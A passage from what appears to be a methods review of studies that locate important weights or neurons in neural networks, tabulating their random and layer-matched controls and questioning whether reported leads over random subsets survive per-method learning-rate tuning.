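| Panigrahi and colleagues | Random; most-changed weights | Random region copied, not retrained | Clear lead when copied |
| Sun and colleagues | Random; neurons from other tasks | No training | Neurons partly specific to their task |
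| Ji and colleagues, zeroing | Random; random by module; largest weights | Random budgets up to 144,064 neurons | Very large lead |
| Iurada and colleagues, zeroing | Masks from other tasks | No training | Same weights dispensable across tasks |
| Hase and colleagues | Other layers | Nine layers per fact | Tracing barely predicts success |

No row in the table includes the full set of controls. Random subsets are fairly common, but only four rows include a layer-matched random subset, and only two include a plain gradient control. Most of the positive results therefore don't show whether the effect came from the choice of layers or from the particular weights, or whether a much simpler score would have found equally effective weights.

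In the training experiments, large leads over random subsets, including those of 55 and 24 points, tend to come from comparisons that used the same learning rate for every method. When Lee and colleagues tuned the rate for each method in unlearning, random vectors tied or won. The studies also differ in their tasks, units and localizers, so this pattern is a reason to doubt the size of the large leads, but it doesn't prove that tuning would remove them.

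Even with layer matching, located weights kept an advantage in the refusal experiment and in the image classifiers, and integrated gradients kept one when choosing dispensable rows. Two of these three results come from zeroing rather than training.

Adewuyi and colleagues trained 20 random masks with reinforcement learning, the most in any of the experiments, but did not compare them with a mask chosen by a localizer. Adding one such mask, with the same share of each tensor, would take one more training run. If it beat all 20 random masks, the rank test would give a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05.
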